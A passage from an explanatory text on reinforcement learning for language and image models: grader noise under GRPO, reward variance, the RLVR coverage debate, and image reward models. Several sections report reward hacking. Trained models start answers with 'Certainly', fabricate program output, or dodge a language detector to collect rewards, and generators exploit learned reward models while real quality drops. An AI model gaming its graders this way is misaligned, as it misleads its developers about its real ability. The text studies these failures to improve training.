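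Hou also tried training with the first prompt. Each step produced 256 answers, of which 0.6 were correct on average. After 80 steps, two runs that differed only in their random numbers had reached accuracies of 8.9% and 1.3%. The difference apparently came mostly from which few answers happened to be correct early on.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how quickly GRPO raises the hit rate p on a single question. With a perfect grader and large groups, the speed is proportional to

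p^1.5 × (1 − p)^1.5

This rate is zero when p is zero, so training never starts on a question the generator can't answer at all. It is about 2,500 times as high at a hit rate of 18.27% as at 0.08%. The formula leaves out anything the generator learns from other questions.

### The same damage in both uses

For selection, Hou generated 32 answers to each of 512 questions with the three-example prompt and used each version of the grader to choose from the same answers. For training, Hou used each version as the reward for 80 steps, then tested the model with the undamaged grader on 1,319 other questions, with one attempt at each. The share of the possible gain is the improvement with the damaged grader divided by the improvement with the undamaged one.

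| Grader | Best of 32 | Share of possible gain | After training | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 0% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Perfect | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1% and 45.9% | 91% and 106% |
| Format only | 21.3% | under 1% | 26.0% and 22.5% | 30% and 16% |

Reversing 10% of the verdicts eliminated 43% of the possible gain from selection but did not measurably reduce the gain from training. The 106% for training doesn't mean that the errors helped, because Hou trained only one model with the perfect grader, and a second run might have scored a few points higher or lower.

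With 30% of the grader's verdicts reversed, selection kept 14% of its gain and succeeded on 28.7% of the questions. A majority vote, which needs no grader, succeeded on 45.5%. A technical failure stopped Hou from testing the models trained with the same error rate on the questions used for the other models. On a separate set of questions, after 60 training steps, they had kept 61% and 83% of the gain from a perfect grader.

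These percentages make training look better than it was, because its possible gain was smaller. With 10% of verdicts reversed, selection still improved by 32 percentage points, compared with 24 and 28 for training. (The questions differed, so this comparison is rough.)

Some of the gain from training may come from putting more probability on the tokens the model already rated most probable, rather than from better arithmetic. The untrained model got 21.4% of a set of validation questions right when the software drew tokens at random, but 42.3% when it always took the most probable token, so this shift alone would raise its score on random draws. Under the second method, training with the perfect grader raised accuracy on those questions from 42.3% to 52.6%, a much smaller improvement than on random draws. The shift could also explain why the format-only reward raised accuracy at all.

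This was one author's experiment on one small model, with two runs for most settings, and accuracy was still rising when some runs ended. I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages, but variation between runs doesn't easily explain the gap between 57% and roughly 100%.

### Why random errors average out in training

Suppose the generator has a hit rate of 5% on some question, and the grader misjudges 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. An answer the grader accepts then has at most about a 32% chance of being correct, however many answers the generator writes.

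In training, the same grader rewards a correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. Correct answers therefore get higher advantages on average, and this adds up over thousands of groups. The undeserved rewards mostly cancel. In a group of eight wrong answers, the grader has a 57% chance of accepting at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. But the next time the generator makes the same mistake, the grader will probably reject it, making the mistake less probable again.

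As training raises the hit rate, it also raises the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the hit rate on the question goes from 5% to 50%, then 90% of the answers that the same grader accepts will be correct. Selection doesn't have this effect because it leaves the generator unchanged.

Rad and colleagues find that the direction of learning depends on a single number,

J = τ − f

where τ is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and f is its false positive rate. If J is positive, the hit rate rises. If J is zero, it drifts, and if J is negative, it falls. Reversing 10% of verdicts gives a J of 0.8. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs while adding random errors to the rewards, and accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

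In their theory, training with a faulty grader always reaches the same final accuracy as training with a perfect one if J is positive, but it can take much longer. With a perfect grader, ten times as much training eventually cuts the remaining failure rate to about a hundredth of what it was. If the grader sometimes rejects correct answers, the same increase cuts the rate only to about a tenth.

GRPO doesn't exactly cancel the main effect of reversed verdicts, although Hou argues that it does. Reversing 10% of verdicts shrinks J, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers, from 1 to 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation is supposed to undo this, but the standard deviation is calculated from the actual verdicts, including the errors. By Rad and colleagues' formula, the difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers is J divided by that standard deviation,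 so at a hit rate of 18.3%, reversing 10% of verdicts makes it about 28% smaller. Hou's optimizer, the algorithm that sets the size of each parameter change, may have made up for some of this.

Other experiments have found larger losses from random errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, accuracy was 20.8% with a perfect grader. When J was 0.3, it was 16.0% if most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6% if most were acceptances of wrong ones. In another study, which used a fixed training time and a KL penalty, losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points depending on the model. The theory predicts equal final accuracy assuming unlimited training and no KL penalty, but few developers meet either condition.

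If the error rates are known, developers can correct the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested a grader that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones. The correction subtracts 0.1 from each reward and divides the result by 0.7, so an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. On average, correct answers then receive 1 and wrong ones 0. For the Qwen and Llama models tested, results with the correction were close to those with perfect rewards. But the method works only if the errors are random.

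### Errors that the generator learns

The format-only grader accepts every wrong answer that has the right tags, so nothing cancels the undeserved reward. In Hou's experiment, models trained with it produced the right format 97% of the time, but their accuracy barely improved.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic grader errors in training on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small models with a perfect grader, then repeated the training with different faults added to the grader. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final accuracy.

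Systematically rejecting correct answers also only delayed learning in most cases. In the most extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese. The other stayed in English but added repetitive words that kept the language detector from recognizing it. Both then learned the arithmetic, since they still had to get the sum right to earn a reward.

Systematically accepting wrong answers did much more damage. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to start with that word. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect grader. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write a Python program for the sum and then make up its output, because it couldn't run the program.

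Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to what tends to accompany each word. Writing code interfered with solving the problem, while writing "Certainly" did not. They also tested many three-word phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start of training caused collapse if the answers containing them were usually worse than average, and caused accuracy to level off if those answers were usually better. Rare phrases that appeared in bad answers mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them.

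The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained models did. With a grader that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, accuracy leveled off. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range to numbers on one side of the correct answer, the grader accepted fewer wrong answers at first, yet the trained models did worse, probably because the narrower range taught them to guess consistently too high or too low.

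Using a perfect grader for one step in ten recovered most of the loss when accuracy had levelled off, but preventing collapse took a perfect grader in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Errors in the answer key are systematic too, because the same wrong answer earns a reward each time its question comes up. Earlier studies reported that models learned almost as well from keys thought to be entirely wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one such key, made from a model's own wrong answers, and found that at least 16% of its entries were correct. They removed those entries and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 percentage points lower than with a correct key, and no better than with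 a reward for format alone. Corrections designed for random errors didn't help when half of the key was wrong.

Zhu and Kang found the same problem in data that people had labelled. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

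### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every pair of answers correctly and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that it also has to give clearly different scores to the outputs that the generator actually produces. They measure this with the *reward variance*:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

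where both averages are over the generator's outputs for a prompt. Suppose a generator writes a good answer half the time and a bad one the other half. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both always rank the good answer first, so both have an accuracy of 100%. But the reward variance is 0.16 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. Best-of-N would choose the same answer with either, because it uses only the ranking. In training, the size of the difference matters. If the advantage is simply the score minus the average, it is 0.4 for the good answer with the first reward model and only 0.01 with the second.

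The argument has two steps. Earlier work had shown that when the reward variance is low, the gradient, which determines how the parameters change, is close to zero. That alone doesn't rule out a quick recovery, since the gradient might grow rapidly once training begins. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't, and that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

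1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score. The paper also proves that, in a simplified model of training, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with a very inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate one only has to score one very good output much higher than everything else, even if it ranks the rest badly.

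The same idea explains why the prompt mattered so much in Hou's work. With a perfect grader that gives 1 or 0, the reward variance is p(1 − p). Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the variance from 0.0008 to 0.15 with the same grader.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models. Human ratings would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true quality. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled with those scores. These models differed in the share of prompts whose comparisons used the generator's own outputs, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The other comparisons used outputs from an existing dataset. They made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance.

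| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the generator's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed version of ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

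The squeezed version raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the less accurate models even worked better than ArmoRM, the model that defined true quality. The less accurate models lost their advantage with longer training, because their improvement stopped sooner and true quality could start to fall.

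After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality. Accuracy on the existing dataset, which is closest to what a public benchmark measures, had a correlation of −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful in general.

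GRPO doesn't necessarily solve the problem. It divides by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +1 and −1 for both reward models in the example above, but this also magnifies any random error in the scores, and an error of 0.02 is enough to hide a difference of 0.02. For their main experiments, Razin and colleagues used RLOO, a related method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In preliminary tests, they multiplied the rewards to increase the variance and saw the same trends as before.

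Because reward variance depends on the generator's outputs, no single reward model is best for training every generator. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and which one produced the largest gain in true quality depended on the generator. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every generator, and training on it produced the largest increase in the reward being trained on. But it was inaccurate, and the generators trained on it didn't improve the most in true quality.

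## Trained and untrained models compared over many attempts

Training on a reward can raise a model's hit rate by making the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, or by enabling it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. A test with one attempt per problem can't distinguish these effects, so since 2025 researchers have compared trained models with their untrained versions over hundreds of attempts at each problem. In many of these comparisons, the untrained model ends up solving more problems, and researchers disagree about what this means.

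### Rewards from a program instead of a learned model

Most of these comparisons concern *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each output and the result serves as the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

The first, experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and learned from rewards alone, without any human-written solutions. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the answers to the same question. An answer could earn two rewards of equal weight. It earned the accuracy reward if it gave the right final answer to a maths problem or a program that passed a set of tests, and the format reward if it put tags around the reasoning.

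The hit rate on AIME 2024, a maths competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. A majority vote among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "verify" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start.

Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for this training because they had seen generators exploit such models in large training runs, scoring well without improving. Retraining the reward model to counter this would have taken more computation and complicated the process. An answer check gives no reward for a wrong number, even if the text around it is persuasive.

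The final DeepSeek-R1 was trained with learned reward models for general requests, such as writing, where no program can check the answer. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared, and the safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Guo and colleagues used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use could lead the generator to exploit them. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the generator's results in programming contests got worse.

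The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% doesn't show whether DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve new problems. Guo and colleagues point out that the base model had been trained on many web pages containing worked maths and code. They think it could therefore already write plausible solutions, and that further training could pick out the good ones.

### How a better model can lose over many attempts

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them in 10% of attempts. After training, the model solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. The coverage formula, applied to each problem and averaged, gives:

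| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | 50% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50% |

Training more than quadruples the average hit rate, but the base model overtakes the trained one at the seventh attempt. By 100 attempts, the base model nearly always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

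A user who takes the first answer is much better off with the trained model. The base model's wider coverage helps only with many attempts and a good verifier.

### Where the curves crossed

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in real models, mostly using trained versions that other developers had released.

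| Task | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Maths with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The starting models for maths were base models, but those for programming and images had already learned to follow instructions, so "untrained" for those tasks means only that they hadn't gone through RLVR. Yue and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples. They drew at least 128 attempts per problem on the maths benchmarks, and 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23.

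The trained versions led at one attempt, but the starting models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model's coverage at 128 attempts was about nine points higher than the trained version's. On AIME24, two trained models began nearly 30 points ahead but eventually fell behind.

To see how the loss develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others:

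| Training steps | Hit rate | Coverage at 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled the hit rate with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 raised the hit rate by 3.2 points and lowered coverage by 4.4 points. Over those 300 steps, the hit rate on the training problems rose much faster, from 26.1% to 42.5%, so the generator was learning a good deal that applied only to those problems. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the training set about 29 times, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times.

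RLVR didn't always reduce coverage. On MATH500, the same model's coverage rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after 150 steps before falling to 95.4%. Yue and colleagues also compared GRPO with five other training algorithms on the Omni-MATH test problems. Coverage after training ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six algorithms ended slightly above the base model's 69.1%. These results show that large gains in the hit rate often come with little or no gain in coverage.

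### Whether training added any solutions

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. They support this partly by listing which problems each version solved. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20. The starting model also solved all of those 20 except problem 430.

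They also tested whether the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions, using a measure called *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp( −average log-probability of each token )

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. It is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and lower if the text is more predictable. For each of two AIME24 problems, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained model. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own lower-perplexity responses.

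This is weaker evidence than the lists of solved problems, because it comes from two problems and an average over tokens can hide a rare but decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model would produce at that point only once in 10,000 attempts. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by less than 1%, although the base model would almost never find it.

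Coverage can be measured, but whether a model has gained or lost a solution must be inferred, because no finite number of failures proves that a hit rate is zero. A problem with a hit rate of 0.1% has a 23% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the hit rate to 1%, that chance rises to 92%, so expected coverage increases even though the model could already solve the problem. If training instead lowers the hit rate from 1% to 0.1%, expected coverage falls even though the model can still solve it.

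Yue and colleagues explain the lack of new solutions by comparing language with the game of Go. A program can learn Go from random play, because the number of possible moves is manageable. Random text almost never solves a maths problem, so RLVR has to start from a model that already writes sensible attempts. Those attempts stay close to what the base model would write, and training can reinforce only what appears among them. The same limit appears in the penalised optimum, where a hit rate of zero stays at zero.

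Training also makes the outputs less varied. To test whether this explained the lost coverage, Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of the trained model's sampling until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight also raised coverage a little. Adding a small KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point on average, left the hit rate about the same and lowered coverage at 128 attempts, so it didn't protect the model's rare solutions.

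### What a stronger model can add

In *distillation*, a model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Guo and colleagues used about 800,000 examples to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. About 600,000 of these were reasoning examples. To collect them, they drew several responses to each prompt from a partly trained DeepSeek model and kept only the correct ones.

Yue and colleagues found that the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had clearly higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. RLVR does not usually produce this result, possibly because of how it trains the model. Imitation raises the probability of every token in the stronger model's solution, even if the smaller model would never have written that solution. RLVR can reinforce a correct solution only after the smaller model produces one.

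However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the distilled model was also trained on far more worked solutions, which came from a much larger model. DeepSeek had trained that larger model with RLVR too, so the experiment shows that a small model can acquire new solutions from another model, but not where the larger model got them.

### Correct answers from bad reasoning

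Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that ordinary coverage counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. A base model can also narrow down the answer without solving the problem.

They therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. They used another language model, with 8 billion parameters, to judge the reasoning and checked that model's reliability by hand. They applied this stricter measure to DAPO-Qwen-32B, which Yue and colleagues had also tested, and to its base model. The base model caught up after enough attempts when only final answers counted, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead at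 every number of attempts up to 1,024.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with correct reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. The average reward is then

average = cα + (1 − c)β

For large groups, GRPO gives the two kinds of attempt these average advantages, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

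correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

faulty reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

If 20% of attempts reason correctly, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the average reward is 0.26 and σ is about 0.44. Attempts with correct reasoning have an average advantage of about +1.46, and the others average about −0.36. A lucky guess still gets a positive advantage, but most attempts with faulty reasoning fail, so training discourages faulty reasoning overall.

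The argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that training adds new solutions. If no attempt contains correct reasoning, the positive advantage has nothing to reinforce. Yue and colleagues could accept the theorem and still maintain that training only makes existing solutions more likely.

The dispute is about how many of the base model's successes were guesses. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the correct answers to problems with hit rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model reached at least one correct answer by valid reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23. On AIME24, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model did so on five of six and the trained model on four of six, with one unclear case left out. They also found that the curves crossed in programming, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass every test by luck.

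These checks cover few problems, and both sides may be right about the models and tests they used. Wen and colleagues' measure also depends on the judge. The measure requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skips steps could lose credit for solutions it had found. But with 1,024 attempts, even a reliable judge has many chances to accept a flawed solution.

### Longer training and problems that base models miss

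According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025), a study from Nvidia, argues that earlier experiments often trained models on a single subject, such as maths, and stopped before the models had properly explored. *ProRL* trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for longer and on a wider range of tasks. It reports that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve in any attempt. Wen and colleagues note that the study also acknowledges some loss of coverage.

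Longer training can move the generator further from its original version if the developer periodically updates the reference model, the earlier version from which the KL penalty measures distance. *ProRL* does this, and Guo and colleagues did it every 400 steps. If the training between updates multiplies the odds of a right answer by 148, as in the earlier example, three such periods could raise a hit rate of one in a million to about 76%. This calculation assumes ideal training, and real runs fall short of it.

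Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a benchmark to test claims of this kind. Base models already solve nearly all the problems on popular maths tests within 1,024 attempts, which leaves little room for a trained model to do better. They therefore looked for problems that base models miss:

1. They collected 53,682 competition problems from two datasets, and removed those with answers that software often misreads.
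2. They kept problems that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model failed to solve in 16 attempts, and took a random sample of these.
3. They kept only problems for which OpenAI's o4-mini or GPT-5-Mini reproduced the recorded answer, to exclude errors in the answer key, and removed any that appeared in standard tests. This left 184.
4. They had 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters attempt each problem 1,024 times.

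At least one of the 21 models failed on 181 of the problems, and all 11 models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues class as base models failed on 41. The *ProRL* model and other small models trained with RLVR did poorly on the benchmark. Two newer models from the Qwen3 family did better, which the researchers attribute to training data that probably resembled the benchmark more closely.

At least for small models, this weakens the case that longer training generally lets models solve new maths problems, but it doesn't refute *ProRL*'s gains on other tasks. The benchmark could also overstate success in future tests, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues count every problem that a trained model solves as a new ability if its base model failed 1,024 times. A base model with a hit rate of 0.1% has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, and a 64% chance of solving the same problem in another 1,024.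 A fair comparison would give the base model a fresh set of attempts too.

They also found seven ways in which checking software marks correct answers as wrong. Some programs read only the first boxed answer, so they reject a solution in which a later answer corrects it. Others reject an answer because the label "Answer:" is missing. A trained model, unlike a base model, has learned the format its checker requires, so these faults can make training appear to improve ability.

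### Training a model to search

Yue and colleagues suggested that training might add more if the model could act, observe the result and act again. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and questions that need two facts. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first identify the director, then search for that person. Here, no number of attempts with a single search can replace the second search.

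For each question, the tool searched ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant. Zhai and colleagues trained one version of the model with GRPO on 200 questions and another to imitate worked examples for the same questions. They then tested all versions on 100 new questions of this kind, with up to five rounds of searching.

| Version | One attempt | Within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3% | 77% |
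| Trained on rewards | 33.5% | 81% |
| Trained by imitation | below both | 73% |

The reward-trained version was slightly worse at one attempt, overtook the original at about four, and had its largest lead at 64 attempts. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in maths. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RLVR can expand what a model can do when it has to gather information in steps.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The four-point lead comes from five questions gained and one lost. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On simpler questions, where the model could run both searches independently, it also gained five and lost one, so the experiment doesn't show that the gain depends on searching in steps. 64 attempts are also too few to show that the original model could never solve the five questions it missed,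 because a model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt would fail all 64 about half the time.

Zhai and colleagues' analysis suggests that training shifted probability towards strategies the model already had. Neither the original nor the reward-trained version gained much from more than two rounds of searching. The reward-trained version mainly got better at turning what it had found into a correct answer. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' account, even though the two studies found opposite changes in coverage.

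The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. Of the ten questions that only one of the two versions solved, the reward-trained version solved nine and the imitation-trained version solved one. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Over 64 attempts at a question, the imitation-trained version used about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the original and 46 for the reward-trained version. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 widened coverage, but imitation doesn't always do so, because copying a narrow set of examples can leave a model with fewer approaches.

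### Protecting the problems a model rarely solves

In July 2026, Zhou proposed that coverage is most likely to shrink on problems that the base model solves rarely, but often enough for repeated attempts to succeed. At a hit rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight answers are entirely wrong and so provide no training signal. Meanwhile, successes on easier problems keep changing the parameters that all problems share. A rare solution may therefore become much less likely before training can reinforce it.

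Zhou's remedy treats each problem according to what the base model can do. The base model makes eight attempts. If at least one is correct, GRPO trains on the problem as usual. If all eight fail, the software ignores the reward for that problem and instead penalises the generator for moving away from the base model's outputs. Zhou tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, using three training runs for each method:

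| Version | Hit rate | Coverage at 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with the remedy | 29.0% | 73.0% |

On the rarely solved problems, ordinary GRPO reduced coverage by 39 points on average, while GRPO with the remedy raised it by about two. Zhou also tried simpler alternatives once each. Applying a KL penalty to every problem gave a hit rate of 23.8% and coverage of 70.3%. Leaving the protected problems out of training gave a hit rate of 26.7% and coverage of 70.5%. Both preserved some coverage, but neither matched the full remedy.

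I would not rely on these figures until someone reproduces them. On two benchmarks, the results for the base model and one GRPO run match Yue and colleagues' published hit rates and coverage to the last decimal, although Zhou reports a much longer training run. Zhou doesn't explain the match. Zhou also reports that ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 rarely solved problems but only 201 problems of all kinds, which is impossible if both counts refer to the same set.

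The explanation is more convincing than the figures. It fits how GRPO works, and it could explain why more random sampling had only a small effect in Yue and colleagues' experiment, since extra randomness can't easily bring back a solution whose probability has fallen almost to zero. The remedy is meant to keep the solutions the base model already had, and Zhou doesn't claim that it finds new ones. Coverage can still rise above the base model's if some of the existing solutions become more likely.

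### From small open models to frontier systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues say that most RLVR studies stop at about 32 billion because of the cost. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was about 20 times as large as the biggest of these models and was trained for longer. At 512 answers per step, it was trained on about 5.3 million answers, compared with roughly 460,000 in Yue and colleagues' 450-step run. Its answers could also be up to eight times as long. A larger base model may produce rare correct solutions more often, and a longer run with more varied problems gives training more chances to reinforce them, but neither effect guarantees wider coverage.

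The mechanism should still apply in part, because training can miss rare solutions in a model of any size. The number of attempts at which the curves cross will probably differ, because it depends on the base model, the problems and the length of training.

Frontier developers also combine methods, which makes the comparison harder to set up. DeepSeek trained the final DeepSeek-R1 to imitate prepared examples, then used RLVR, then trained it to imitate selected answers, and then trained it on rewards again. Comparing it with its base model would measure the combined effect of all four stages. To isolate the effect of RLVR, researchers would need the versions from just before and just after each reward stage, and enough computing time for hundreds of long attempts at every problem.

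Outside researchers usually can't get the versions of closed models from before reward training. GPT-6 Astra, a frontier system, solved open Erdős problems with proofs that mathematicians had not found, but those solutions alone don't show whether reward training made the proofs possible or only made them more likely, for example by raising their probability from one in a million to one in three.

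## Image generators trained on a reward

Someone who asks an image generator for three red cubes to the left of a blue ball may get two cubes, a red ball, or the right objects in the wrong places. Researchers use reward models and automatic checks to pick the best of many pictures and to train generators to get such prompts right on the first attempt.

### From random noise to a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models or flow models. To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real pictures in small steps and train a neural network to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt.

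A flow model learns a direction instead. During training, the software blends a real picture x₀ with random noise x₁:

x = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

Here t runs from 0 (the picture) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the blend and the prompt, and learns to predict v = x₁ − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. Generation starts at t = 1 and moves in the opposite direction until t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow model, normally takes 40 steps.

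This training penalises errors averaged over the whole picture. It doesn't check separately whether there are three cubes or four.

### A test for objects, counts, colours and positions

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) measures such mistakes with 553 prompts written from templates such as "a photo of a/an [COLOR] [OBJECT]". An object detector finds the objects in each picture, counts them and compares their positions. Another model classifies the colour of each object, with the background greyed out. A picture passes only if it matches everything in the prompt.

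The GenEval score is the share of pictures that pass, averaged over six categories. *ReNO* (2024) explains that the test uses four random starting points and averages the results. The score is therefore an average hit rate, with the detector and colour classifier as the verifier.

Ghosh and colleagues also asked people to judge 1,200 pictures. GenEval agreed with a person 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between two people. The detector has trouble with clip art and with overlapping objects of the same type, and holes in an object can cause errors in the colour classifier.

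*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws the right number of objects 50% of the time, puts two objects in the right positions 24% of the time, and gives two objects the right colours 52% of the time. If the prompt about cubes requires all three and the successes are independent, the hit rate is about 6%, or one in 16 attempts. This is a rough estimate, partly because a missing object counts as a failure in both the position and colour tests.

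### ImageReward: learning from people's rankings

Other qualities, such as beauty, are harder to check. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an early reward model for general image prompts. They used prompts written by real users, each with four to nine pictures. Annotators rated every picture for how well it matched the prompt, how realistic it was and whether it was harmless, then ranked the pictures from best to worst. Two months of work produced 136,892 comparisons for 8,878 prompts.

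Xu and colleagues built the reward model from BLIP, an existing model that relates pictures to text, by adding a layer that outputs one score. They trained it with the same Bradley–Terry loss as the reward models for summaries. The model overfitted quickly, so they kept 70% of BLIP's transformer layers fixed.

On new prompts, ImageReward chose the same picture as a person in 65.1% of pairs. CLIP, a widely used model that measures how well a picture matches a text, did so in 54.8%. Annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time on a separate set. As with summaries, accuracy rose slowly with more data. Going from about 1,000 training prompts to 8,000 raised ImageReward's accuracy by two percentage points.

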